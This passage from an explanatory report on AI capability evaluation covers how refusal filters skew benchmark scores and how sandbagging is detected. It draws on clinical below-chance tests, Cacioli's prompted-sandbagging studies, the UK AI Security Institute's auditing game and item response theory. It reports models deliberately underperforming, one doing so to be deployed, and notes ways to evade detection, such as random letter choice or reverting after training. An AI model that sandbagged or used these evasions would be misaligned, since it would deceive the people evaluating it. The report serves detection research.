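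Even a low refusal rate can matter when two models have close scores. Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks, and their average scores were 92.9 and 92.0. Tessl had excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Scoring those as zero for Fable 5 would lower its average to 90.3. Tessl acknowledged that the near-tie applied only to tasks Fable 5 had not refused.

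### Scores that change when the filter changes

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after launch and later re-released it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, which tests models on professional work, found that the re-released model scored 54.8 percent on a software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. Its results on other professional tasks were nearly unchanged. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, which flagged more harmless coding requests. A score can therefore fall even if the model has lost no ability.

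Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports a change in the opposite direction. New filters cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests, mainly by allowing everyday questions about health and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5. The change should raise scores on general science tests much more than on hazardous-knowledge tests. It also makes excluding refusals from the score more misleading, because a larger share of the questions still blocked are ones the test is meant to cover.

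When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, fallback models produced about 4 percent of the output tokens in its index. The June figure of 8 percent counted tasks, and a blocked task may use many tokens or few, so the two figures don't show that fallback halved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the version released in November still has strong cybersecurity and biology filters. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, offered to organisations that Anthropic has vetted for work in those fields. Testing a version without the relevant filters is the most direct way to measure the model's knowledge.

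The software that connects a model to a test can also affect how often the model refuses. On one biology test, LatchBio saw Fable 5.1 refuse 49.3 percent of the time through a program called Pi and 16.8 percent through Anthropic's Claude Code. If refusals counted as wrong, a model that was right on 80 percent of the questions it answered would score 41 percent at the first rate and 67 percent at the second. On most of LatchBio's tests, Opus 5 refused more often through Claude Code than through Pi. Many of Fable 5.1's refusals came after it had begun to analyse the data, so an evaluator can't find them all by checking whether the model started to reply.

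### Refusal rates across developers

Fable 5 is an unusually cautious product, but refusal rates already varied widely among leading models. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener and Brkić (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 biology research prompts in May 2026. The prompts form 47 sets of three, and each set keeps the same kind of task while the biological risk rises from benign to borderline to dual-use (useful for both legitimate research and harm). The models' strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent.

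These were open research requests, so the rates don't carry over directly to multiple-choice tests, but they show how much refusals could distort a comparison. If two models refused at these rates and were both right on 80 percent of the questions they answered, counting refusals as wrong would give them scores of 79.9 and 4.3 percent.

A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model refuses the right things. Weidener and Brkić used Youden's J to measure how selectively models refuse. Here, J is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses, so it is zero for a model that refuses every prompt or none. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Nine of 18 models often gave hedged but partly helpful replies to the dual-use prompts, which a simple count of refusals misses. Evaluators who mark written answers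 need to decide in advance how to score such replies.

In a conference abstract on the same test, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic report that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high through Anthropic's interface as through other developers'. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few models (95 percent interval, about 6 to 78). Nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals (99.8 percent) carried the same reason code. The researchers infer that the difference comes mainly from the systems around the models, not from their weights. If that is right, a score obtained through the public interface is weak evidence about the weights, even if the test has many questions.

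SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found a similarly wide range of refusal rates with 542 prompts and 52 models. The least cautious model refused under 10 percent of the dangerous prompts, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Almost every model answered almost every harmless prompt, and the harmless prompts that were refused were mostly close to dangerous topics. During the three-month study, Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30 percent more of the dangerous prompts because Google had added refusals in the interface. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious over the same period. Published scores therefore need to include the date and the number of refusals as well as the model name.

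### Demanding a letter

Whether a model refuses also depends on the form of the question. Epifantsev and colleagues showed this in November 2026 by asking two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, all 3,668 WMDP questions in two forms. The multiple-choice version included an instruction to reply with only the letter of the correct answer. For the open version, the researchers removed the options and reworded 830 questions that didn't make sense without them.

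Epifantsev and colleagues sampled ten replies to each open question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and searched them for phrases such as "I cannot". Llama refused in 3,713 of 36,680 replies (10.1 percent) and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (1.3 percent). They then sorted the questions into three groups, according to whether Llama had refused in none, one to five, or at least six of its ten replies. For Qwen, they used only two groups, questions it had never refused and questions it had refused at least once.

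In the multiple-choice version, a response counted as a refusal if the most probable next token in the model's whole vocabulary was not A, B, C or D. Unlike ordinary letter scoring, this check can register a refusal. The models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had usually refused in open form. They also answered the questions refused in open form correctly about as often as the others. In several subject areas, Llama did at least as well on the questions it had usually refused as on those it had never refused.

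The researchers found no significant correlation between refusals and correct answers, but that alone doesn't prove the two are unrelated. They read only the first token of each multiple-choice reply, so they would also have missed cases where a model gave a letter and then declined to explain it. Still, both models almost never refused at that first token.

Epifantsev and colleagues also examined the series of layers through which each model processes a prompt. They used a tuned lens, a tool that converts the unfinished result at any layer into a prediction of the next token. With multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The probability of "I", which began nearly all of Llama's refusals, stayed near zero throughout. With open questions that Llama usually refused, the probability of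 "I" rose gradually from about layer 11.

For a second measurement, the researchers computed the average difference between the model's internal activity on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. They then measured how closely the activity on each question aligned with the direction of this difference, where 0 means no alignment and 1 means complete alignment. At the layer where the signal was strongest, open questions that Llama usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12. The same questions in multiple-choice form scored about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Qwen showed a similar but much weaker pattern, based on few refused questions.

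To test for a cause, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters. Llama's average probability for the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and its probability for "I" rose from under 0.01 to 0.05. Switching off ten random heads from the same layers changed little. This is evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect is modest, since a letter was still much more likely than "I". Refusals didn't reappear in Qwen.

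The most useful result for an evaluator is that telling the model to reply with only a letter appeared to reduce refusals. The researchers tested this on 154 questions that Llama had usually refused in open form but answered correctly by letter. When the prompt contained the question and options but not the instruction, the probability of "I", which they treated as a sign of refusal, was about 0.5. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three different wordings gave similar results, and Qwen also settled on a letter only when the instruction was present. So the options alone don't prevent refusals. But some of the probability on "I" may belong to replies such as "I would choose B", because the researchers had checked only on open questions that the word signals refusal.

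Refusals can therefore explain a near-chance result from these two models only if the models may write freely instead of having to answer with a letter. In that case, the evaluator has to count the refusals. Extra answer options, such as the "I don't know" that most unlearned models chose in an earlier experiment, can lower the score in the same way, so the evaluator has to count those choices too. A high score on a forced-letter test is no evidence about safeguards, because a model that would refuse every question in conversation could score the same as one that would answer them all.

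These results concern refusals that developers trained into two small models. A separate filter can block a question before the model can choose an answer. Anthropic's filters blocked at least 37.6 percent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, even though it is a multiple-choice test.

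## Models instructed to underperform

Sandbagging is harder for an evaluator to spot than most refusals, because the model answers with an ordinary letter that is wrong. Van der Weij and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *AI Sandbagging* (2024). According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), their prompt told a model to give a wrong answer whenever a correct one might provide dangerous information. The model then got questions wrong that it readily answered under control instructions. Tice, Kreer and colleagues note in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) that van der Weij's models underperformed on chosen tests while keeping their general performance.

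The models were instructed to underperform, so the result doesn't show that a model would sandbag without being told to. But it does show that whoever writes a model's instructions can lower its score on a hazardous-knowledge test without changing its other scores.

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with people who fake memory or hearing loss. One of their methods relies on the fact that a person has to know the right answer to deliberately avoid it.

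### The clinical test

Clinicians first used the method to check claims of hearing loss. Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, describes its use with suspects who say they can't remember a crime. The examiner asks about details that only the police and the culprit should know, and offers two equally plausible answers to each question. A person with no memory of the crime has to guess, and should get about half right. A score well below half suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them.

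Jelicic's example is a man who said he had no memory of stabbing his girlfriend. The examiners wrote 25 questions and asked ten forensic psychologists to choose the more plausible answer to each. The examiners then dropped five questions because one answer was plainly more plausible. The suspect answered the other 20 and got 6 right.

A one-sided binomial test gives the probability that someone guessing among k options would get x or fewer of n questions right:

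P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(n, i) × (1/k)^i × (1 − 1/k)^(n − i), summed over i from 0 to x

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i questions are right. With 20 two-option questions, there are 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and 60,460 of them have six or fewer right. The probability is therefore 5.8 percent, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. The probability of five or fewer right answers is 2.1 percent, so a score of five would have met the threshold.

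If the man was guessing, the probability of a score this low is 5.8 percent. Jelicic mistakenly reads this as a chance of less than 6 percent that the amnesia was genuine. That chance also depends on how common feigning is. Suppose half of all feigners score six or less. If half of the people who take the test are feigning, about 10 percent of those who score that low have genuine amnesia. If only one in ten is feigning, about 51 percent do. An evaluator who finds a low score in an AI model also has to consider how likely sandbagging was before seeing the score.

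Clinicians treat a score far enough below chance as unusually strong evidence of deliberate underperformance. The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2021) says that such a score indicates "a willful avoidance of the correct response". It allows no other failure on a single test of this kind to support a conclusion of malingering by itself, and it also requires that the person have something to gain.

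Many feigners don't score below chance, however. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reviews laboratory studies in which below-chance scores identified 40 to 60 percent of the people told to feign, while about 95 percent of genuine performers passed. Around 40 percent of participants said they had picked wrong answers. Another 45 to 50 percent had mixed right and wrong answers to look like they were guessing, which a below-chance test can't detect.

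Clinicians have tried to catch more feigners by using several tests or relaxing the threshold. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) found that using several tests produced more below-chance results than using one, among 1,032 people examined for legal cases. *Determination of the smoking gun of intent* (Binder and Chafetz, 2017) argues for a threshold of 20 percent instead of 5. The suspect with six right answers would then fail, but so would up to one in five people who were honestly guessing.

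### Below chance with more than two options

The more options each question has, the closer the chance score is to zero. Getting every question wrong is significantly below chance at the 5 percent level only if the test has at least five questions with two options, 11 with four or 29 with ten. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) gives thresholds for hearing tests with 2 to 10 options, but it uses the probability of getting exactly a given score instead of that score or lower. By its rule, 20 right answers on 100 four-option questions would be significantly below chance, although a guesser scores 20 or lower about 15 percent of the time. With the tail probability in the formula above, the highest score significantly below chance is 17.

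On WMDP's 1,273 four-option biology questions, a score of about 23 percent is low enough to distinguish from the 25 percent expected from guessing. If a model avoids the right answer on a fraction v of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is (1 − v)/k, where k is the number of options, so v = 1 − k × score. A score of 23 percent therefore corresponds to avoiding the right answer on 8 percent of the questions.

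A below-chance score on WMDP is weaker evidence of avoiding correct answers than one in a police case. The forensic examiners removed questions on which one answer looked more plausible. On a knowledge test, however, tempting wrong options or refusals marked as errors can bring a score below chance without any avoidance. Giving the questions to other models of similar ability is a useful check. If they also score below chance, the questions are probably misleading.

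### Three small models told to do badly

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) reported a pilot study of whether the clinical sign appears in language models. Cacioli preregistered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The study tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Cacioli took 500 questions from each of four subjects and used only questions with exactly ten options, so chance was 10 percent.

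One prompt asked for honest answers. Another told the model to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model. A third, used on about 167 questions per subject, told it to pick the answer it considered least likely to be correct. All three asked for a single letter without reasoning.

| Model | Subject | Honest | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
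| Qwen-2.5-7B | Physics | 33.8% | 26.8% | 3.0% |
| | Law | 30.0% | 30.6% | 12.0% |
| | Psychology | 63.2% | 61.6% | 5.4% |
| | Economics | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Physics | 27.4% | 16.6% | 10.8% |
| | Law | 26.4% | 15.6% | 15.1% |
| | Psychology | 57.6% | 41.8% | 34.3% |
| | Economics | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Physics | 25.7% | 22.4% | 5.4% |
| | Law | 27.4% | 23.8% | 8.4% |
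| | Psychology | 62.6% | 60.4% | 3.0% |
| | Economics | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |

Cacioli ran a binomial test for each of the 12 combinations of model and subject. To account for the number of tests, Cacioli divided the significance threshold of 1 percent by 12, so a score on 500 questions had to be about 6 percent or lower to count. The plan required at least three such scores among the models told to underperform. There were none, and the lowest was 15.6 percent.

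For Qwen and Phi, this provides little evidence about the clinical sign, because they mostly did not follow the instruction. They gave the same letter as before on 61 to 89 percent of the questions, depending on the subject.

Both models could avoid right answers when given a more specific instruction. When told to pick the least likely answer, Qwen scored only 2.4 percent in economics, and four of the two models' eight scores were low enough to pass the strict test. In physics, Qwen's honest score of 33.8 percent corresponds to knowing 26 percent of the answers, but its score of 3.0 percent under this instruction corresponds to avoiding the right answer on 70 percent of the questions. This may be partly because a model needs less knowledge to see that an answer isn't the worst of ten than to see that it is the best. Surface clues could also contribute if the right option seldom looks like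 the odd one out.

Llama followed the instruction to underperform, and its scores fell by 11 to 19 points, but it did so largely by favoring the letters E and F. Under the instruction, 31.8 percent of its answers were E and 26.1 percent were F, whereas its honest answers were spread fairly evenly. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, the model scored 32.7 points higher when told to do badly than when told to answer honestly.

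Cacioli measured the crowding with normalised entropy, which is 1 when a model uses all ten letters equally often and 0 when it uses only one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.977 to 0.793. An evaluator can calculate it from the answers alone, without the model's weights or probabilities.

### What happened when the options moved

The pilot kept the options in their original order, so Llama might have been choosing options for their text, which often appeared at E and F. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli retested the same models on the same 2,000 questions, both with the options in their original order and with each question's options rotated by one to nine places.

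Rotating the answer options hardly changed how often Llama chose each letter when it was told to underperform. It chose E for 51.2 percent of questions in the original order and 49.9 percent after rotation, and F for 17.2 and 17.5 percent. After rotation, it scored 72.1 percent on questions with the right answer at E and 4.3 percent on those with the right answer at A. When it wasn't told to underperform, it scored 38.0 percent across all positions.

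The text of the questions still affected the model's choices, however. If Llama had ignored the text, it would have picked E about half the time regardless of the right answer, and so scored about 50 percent on questions where E was right. It scored 72.1 percent on those questions. It scored 33.3 percent on questions where F was right, though F made up only 17.5 percent of its answers. Llama therefore still tended towards right answers, which is the opposite of the pattern the clinical test is meant to detect. Its total score of 21.7 percent was also well above chance.

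The preregistered main test, which compared answers to individual questions, was inconclusive. Cacioli had expected a model that answers by position to keep the same letter on more than half of the questions after rotation, but Llama did so on only 37.3 percent. Unrelated answers with these letter counts would match on about 31 percent. On another 19.7 percent of the questions, Llama chose the same option text under its new letter, compared with about 8 percent expected from unrelated answers. Llama's overall preference for E was stable, but which questions it answered with E depended partly on the content of the options.

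The follow-up did not reproduce every detail of the pilot. Llama answered E 51 percent of the time, up from 32 percent in the pilot, though the questions and their order were the same. Cacioli reports the stronger effect but doesn't explain it. Llama's honest score also changed slightly, from about 40 to 38 percent, so something in the set-up was probably different. Phi leaned towards J in the pilot, but its most common letter in the follow-up was D. An evaluator therefore shouldn't look for a particular letter, even in a model tested before.

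### Asking for avoidance produced a chance score

Cacioli's next study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), varied how precisely the prompt described the task. It used the same questions with Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows Llama-3-8B's results under five of the six adverse instructions, next to its honest result.

| Instruction | Score | Most common letter | Its share of answers |
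|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38.4% | B | 14.4% |
| Vague adversarial instruction | 29.9% | G | 23.2% |
| Underperform | 21.7% | E | 49.6% |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2% | E | 53.3% |
| Invert the answer | 13.5% | G | 32.7% |
| Find the right answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | I | 99.9% |

The last instruction describes the behavior the clinical test is designed to detect, and a model that followed it would score far below 10 percent. Llama-3-8B instead chose option I almost every time. Option I was correct on about a tenth of the questions, so the model scored 9.9 percent. By the know-or-guess formula, its known fraction was 32 percent under the honest prompt and zero under this one. An evaluator who saw only the score would have concluded that the model knew nothing, but one who also counted how often it chose each letter would have seen that something was wrong.

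Both models also answered with the letter I every time when Cacioli gave them a prompt with the answer format but no question. The two-step instruction may have been too complicated for models of this size, so that they fell back on a default letter. But the study tested only one two-step instruction, so something other than the number of steps may be the cause.

With the simpler instructions to underperform or to imitate a weaker model, Llama-3-8B chose E disproportionately often but still did better on questions it had answered correctly under the honest prompt. The rank correlation between a question's difficulty and getting it right was −0.37 with the instruction to underperform and −0.18 with the instruction to imitate a weaker model, where zero would mean that difficulty made no difference. Cacioli recommends checking for this correlation before discarding a run with lopsided letter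 counts, since some of the answers still carry information. However, difficulty was measured from the same model's honest answers, which an evaluator wouldn't have if the model were really sandbagging. Difficulty measured on other models could be used instead, but it would be less precise.

### Using letter counts on other models

The evidence for letter crowding as a sign of sandbagging is narrow. It comes from one researcher, and mainly from two closely related Llama models answering one set of 2,000 questions. The models ran in compressed form, without reasoning, and usually gave the single most probable answer. The prompts openly told them to do badly. A larger model, a four-option test or a less direct instruction could produce a different pattern. Cacioli has published the code and data, so others can check the results.

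Tice and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a stronger instruction can produce a below-chance score. Their prompt told models to get "the vast majority of these questions incorrect". They then added random noise to the models' weights and divided the best score with noise by the score without it. For Phi-3-medium, a larger relative of the Phi model in Cacioli's pilot, the ratio on a set of school science questions was 10.3. Since no score can exceed 100 percent, the score without noise must have been about 10 percent or less, while guessing would score roughly 25 percent because most of the questions have four options. The ratios for the other models are too small to show whether they fell below chance. The clinical sign can therefore appear in language models, but this seems to depend on both the model and the wording of the instruction.

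A model with a reason to underperform may not aim to score below chance. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes another experiment, in which a model learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of a set of mathematics questions right. It scored lower than it did without this information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. An incentive like this rewards a score just under the limit, and a model that aims for that score will not fall below chance, however much it knows.

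Letter counts can also wrongly suggest deliberate underperformance, because other models favor certain letters too, especially on questions where they are unsure. An evaluator should therefore compare the letter counts on a hazardous-knowledge test with those on harmless questions that the model finds about equally hard. If the answers concentrate on one letter only when the subject is dangerous, deliberate underperformance becomes much more plausible, although a narrow form of unlearning could produce the same pattern. Cacioli hasn't measured how often other kinds of high-pressure prompt cause this concentration in models that are not deliberately underperforming.

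### Random answers leave no trace

Suppose a model knows every answer but picks each letter at random, with equal probability and without regard to the question. On n questions with k options each, every sequence of letters then has probability (1/k)^n, the same as for a respondent who knows nothing and guesses the same way. Both have an expected score of 1/k and choose each letter equally often, apart from sampling error. No calculation based on the letters alone can therefore tell them apart, however long the test is. Rotating the options doesn't help, because the model answers the rotated questions at random too.

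When people who feign an inability try to produce a random sequence of two choices, they switch between them about 60 percent of the time instead of 50. Orthey and colleagues tested whether this tendency could identify 73 students who pretended to be red-green colour-blind and deliberately mixed right and wrong answers. Over 100 trials, the number of right answers did not help distinguish the students from simulated guessers. The number of switches between right and wrong answers worked better. Given one student and one simulated guesser, it identified the student 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

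The researchers also made the colours fainter on some trials, which should make no difference to someone who can't tell red from green. Accuracy varied significantly with the strength of the colour for 28 percent of the students who saw these trials, compared with 5 percent of the simulated guessers. These students let how hard a trial looked affect their answers. An evaluator could check whether a model makes the same mistake by making some questions look easier or harder without affecting a guesser's chances.

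A small language model would probably make such mistakes, given how readily Llama defaulted to E. But a developer who wanted to hide a model's knowledge could use ordinary software to choose the letters. A capable model might do nearly as well without software, for example by basing its choice on the number of words in each question. To identify such a model, evaluators need evidence other than its letters, such as its written reasoning, its internal activity, or how its score changes after further training.

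## The UK AI Security Institute's test of sandbagging detection

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a blind test of several kinds of evidence for sandbagging, including models' written reasoning, internal activity and response to further training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes how one team trained models to hide ability and a second team tried to identify them. The second team classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once it could also train the models. But training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance every time.

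### How the game worked

The first team, called the red team, prepared five models and chose five tasks. Two of the models were sandbaggers, trained to do worse unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers prove that a sandbagger still had the ability, because a model that had lost it couldn't do much better with the password. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. The other three models were harmless decoys, whose scores had to stay within five percentage points of their original models' scores.

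The tasks were reasoning puzzles, writing code, hacking exercises, tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and GPQA Diamond, the four-option science test discussed earlier.

The second team, the blue team, had three or four people. It received the models' weights, their scores and full transcripts of the tests, including every instruction in the prompts. It also had Llama-3.1-8B, which it knew to be honest, for comparison. The rules barred it from comparing the suspect models with each other or working out which public models they came from. It had 160 person-hours for the first phase and another 80 for the second, when it could also train the models on up to 16 worked examples per task.

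The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the blue team gave each model.

| Model | What the red team had done | First phase | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it underperform on all five tasks, by 4 to 37 points | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it underperform on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overuses double negatives and repeats answer options | 92% | 92% |
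| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes reasons in Greek, Chinese or Arabic | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to assign each sandbagger at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging and each harmless model at most 50 percent. Taylor and colleagues think these thresholds led the team to exaggerate, so its figures above 90 percent are probably not its real estimates. In its first report, the team still got the most important decision wrong by naming Cedar as the only model that should be deployed.

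Someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about one time in five, so the first result doesn't show that the methods were worse than guessing, but it gives no sign that they were better. The blue team had done better in an easier practice game, where the harmless models had no odd habits. It put the chance of sandbagging at 15 to 30 percent for the harmless models and at 91 and 49 percent for the two sandbaggers.

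### Why harmless models raised alarms

Tests of outputs alone failed when a sandbagging model resembled a weaker one. They also made models that were not sandbagging look as if they were, because the blue team was searching for unusual behaviour and the red team had added some to these models. An AI agent that read Baobab's GPQA transcripts found garbled arithmetic and a score of 49.9 percent, and suggested that a score so close to half might be deliberate.

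Yew is the most useful case for interpreting near-chance scores. It was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the blue team's honest comparison model, but with 300 extra layers that pass their input on unchanged. It therefore had 73 billion parameters but the ability of an 8-billion-parameter model. On GPQA it scored 26 percent, one point above chance. The blue team expected a higher score from such a large model and put the probability that it was sandbagging on that test at 90 percent.

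The original Llama model, which performs the same calculation, scored 30 percent. The know-or-guess formula converts the two scores into known fractions of 1 and 7 percent, although the scores differed only because of variation between runs. A near-chance score that is surprisingly low for a model's size is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, unless the evaluator has another reason to think the model can do better.

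The blue team also tried 16 system prompts, which are standing instructions given before a question. It reasoned that an irrelevant prompt, such as a psalm, shouldn't help an honest model, so a higher score would be suspicious. But some honest models improved with apparently irrelevant prompts, and different models responded to different ones. The comparison with Llama therefore couldn't show how much an honest model might improve.

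Some improvements had simple explanations that the team missed. Maple's success rate at tic-tac-toe rose from 5 to 48 percent when the prompt included an example of a successful game. The team took this as strong evidence of sandbagging, but the opponent always played the same way, so any model could win by copying the moves in the example.

### Why probes were hard to trust

The blue team also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The team told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, gave it true and false statements, and trained the probe to distinguish the model's activity under the two instructions. A high probe score during a test suggests that the model's activity resembles its activity when it was told to be dishonest.

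Probes gave the best evidence in the first phase. Cedar's probe scores were clearly higher than the honest Llama model's on many tasks, and no other model's scores rose as consistently. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's probe scores were lower when they supplied the password. The blue team had seen the high scores but didn't trust them enough to act.

There were good reasons to doubt the probes. Double negatives triggered them in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team couldn't cleanly remove this effect. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. Oak's probe failed a basic check, because its scores didn't rise when the team told the model to underperform. Even Cedar's results had a puzzling exception in tic-tac-toe, where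 probe scores tended to be higher when the model played well than when it blundered.

A probe needs examples of honest behaviour for comparison, and these are hard to find for a model that may be sandbagging. The model probably behaves honestly in ordinary conversations, but these differ from test questions in many other ways. Test questions would be a closer match, but the model may be underperforming on them.

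*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* found a related problem. Probes trained on honest and deceptive text had learned to recognise which model they were applied to. They detected 89 percent of sandbagging cases when the data mixed several models, but only 2 percent when the honest and sandbagging answers came from the same model.

If a model scores near chance on a hazardous-knowledge test and its probe scores are high on that test but not on equally difficult harmless questions, the evaluator has good reason to investigate further. Low probe scores are much less informative, because the probe may not work on that model, as with Oak, or may not respond to the kind of sandbagging the model is doing. An evaluator should at least check that probe scores rise when the model is told to underperform.

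### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team looked for a question that Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, consistently answered correctly and the suspect model consistently got wrong. It trained the suspect model on one worked answer to that question, up to 64 times. It then tested versions saved at several points during training and kept the best score. One answer can't teach a model the rest of the subject, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability.

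The table shows the results on GPQA.

| Model | Sandbagging on GPQA? | Before | After | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 37% | 54% | 17 |
| Baobab | No | 55% | 65% | 10 |
| Yew | No | 26% | 35% | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 30% | 36% | 6 |
| Maple | No | 49% | 54% | 5 |
| Oak | No | 49% | 54% | 5 |

With the password, Cedar scored 45 percent, so it had been hiding only 8 of the 17 points. The other 9 are similar to what the honest models gained. Oak's score on the hacking tasks rose from 28 to 64 percent after one demonstration, but only to 41 percent with the password. The size of the improvement therefore doesn't show how much a model was hiding. Part of each rise may also be luck, because the team kept the best of several scores.

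Training is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The blue team remained wrongly convinced that Baobab was sandbagging on GPQA because of its 10-point gain. But training brought both sandbaggers to at least their password scores on every task where they had been underperforming. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do needs the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look into this kind of training for tests of dangerous capabilities.

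Yew's result shows that honest models need it too. Its score rose from 26 to 35 percent, raising its estimated known fraction from 1 to 13 percent. Both estimates are rough because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. Still, a report based on the first score could have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge, when it was only poorly prepared for the test.

The demonstration has to come from a test on which the model is underperforming. Training Cedar on one GPQA answer raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41, because it was underperforming on all three tasks. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score, and the blue team ran out of time to train it on a hacking example. The team took the lack of improvement as evidence that Oak was not sandbagging and lowered its estimated probability of sandbagging from 93 to 49 percent, which turned the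 team's only correct answer from the first phase into a wrong one.

The blue team also trained the models on about 4,000 examples of complying with harmful requests, in case the models were treating the tests as requests they should refuse. Refusals almost disappeared, but no model's test scores improved, and most fell.

If a model scores 25 percent on a hazardous biology test both before and after training on a worked answer from a harmless science test, it could still be hiding what it knows about hazardous biology, as Oak hid its hacking ability. Training on a worked answer from the hazardous test would be a much better check, but *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the project, notes that testers outside the developer don't always have the access they need to train a model.

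### Why real cases may differ

Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so those models never had to work out when or how to do it. A model that began sandbagging for reasons of its own might have to reason about it first, and evaluators might be able to read that reasoning. It might also represent its own behaviour more clearly, which could make probes and direct questions more effective. But it might adapt to resist attempts to bring out its ability, so training on one demonstration could work less well than it did in this test.

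After the game, the researchers tried the noise test that Tice and colleagues had used, and the results depended on the kind of sandbagging. The ratio of a model's best score with noise to its ordinary score averaged 1.09 on tasks where the model was sandbagging and 1.04 on other tasks. In models that were only told to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2. A method that works well on instructed models may therefore miss sandbagging in trained ones.

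Taylor, Black and colleagues raise a more basic problem in the online commentary *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*. Like a model with a password, an honest model that needs a particular prompt to do its best does better in some circumstances than in others. Some of the blue team's false alarms may therefore have been correct detections of innocent underperformance. The researchers could have trained the harmless models to their full ability before the game, but models in real evaluations are not in that state.

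The game was also too small to give detection rates. It had one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice game, and all the sandbaggers came from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All five tasks had answers that a computer could check, unlike much dangerous work.

The later paper *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that training can still remove sandbagging when the supervisor can't reliably check the answers, if developers combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. MATS, a research programme that lists the paper among its fellows' work, says this works only if the model can't tell training from deployment. Otherwise it can perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. If a model still scores near chance after training on the test itself, that is much stronger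 evidence of ignorance than an ordinary near-chance score, but a safety case would still have to show that the training was adequate to elicit the model's abilities.

### Failing easy questions and passing hard ones

Like the below-chance tests and letter counts that Cacioli studied, the person-fit method needs only a model's answers. It also needs results from many other models on the same questions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to safety tests, using 192 models. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses a table of results to estimate how able each respondent is and how hard each question is. The version they used gives the probability that a model passes a question as

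P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of passing.

Once the evaluator has these probabilities, a person-fit statistic measures how plausible a model's pattern of passes and failures is for its estimated ability. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones fits badly, even if its total score looks normal. The statistic that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used is called l_z:

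l = (sum of ln P over questions passed) + (sum of ln(1 − P) over questions failed)

l_z = (l − expected l) / (standard deviation of l)

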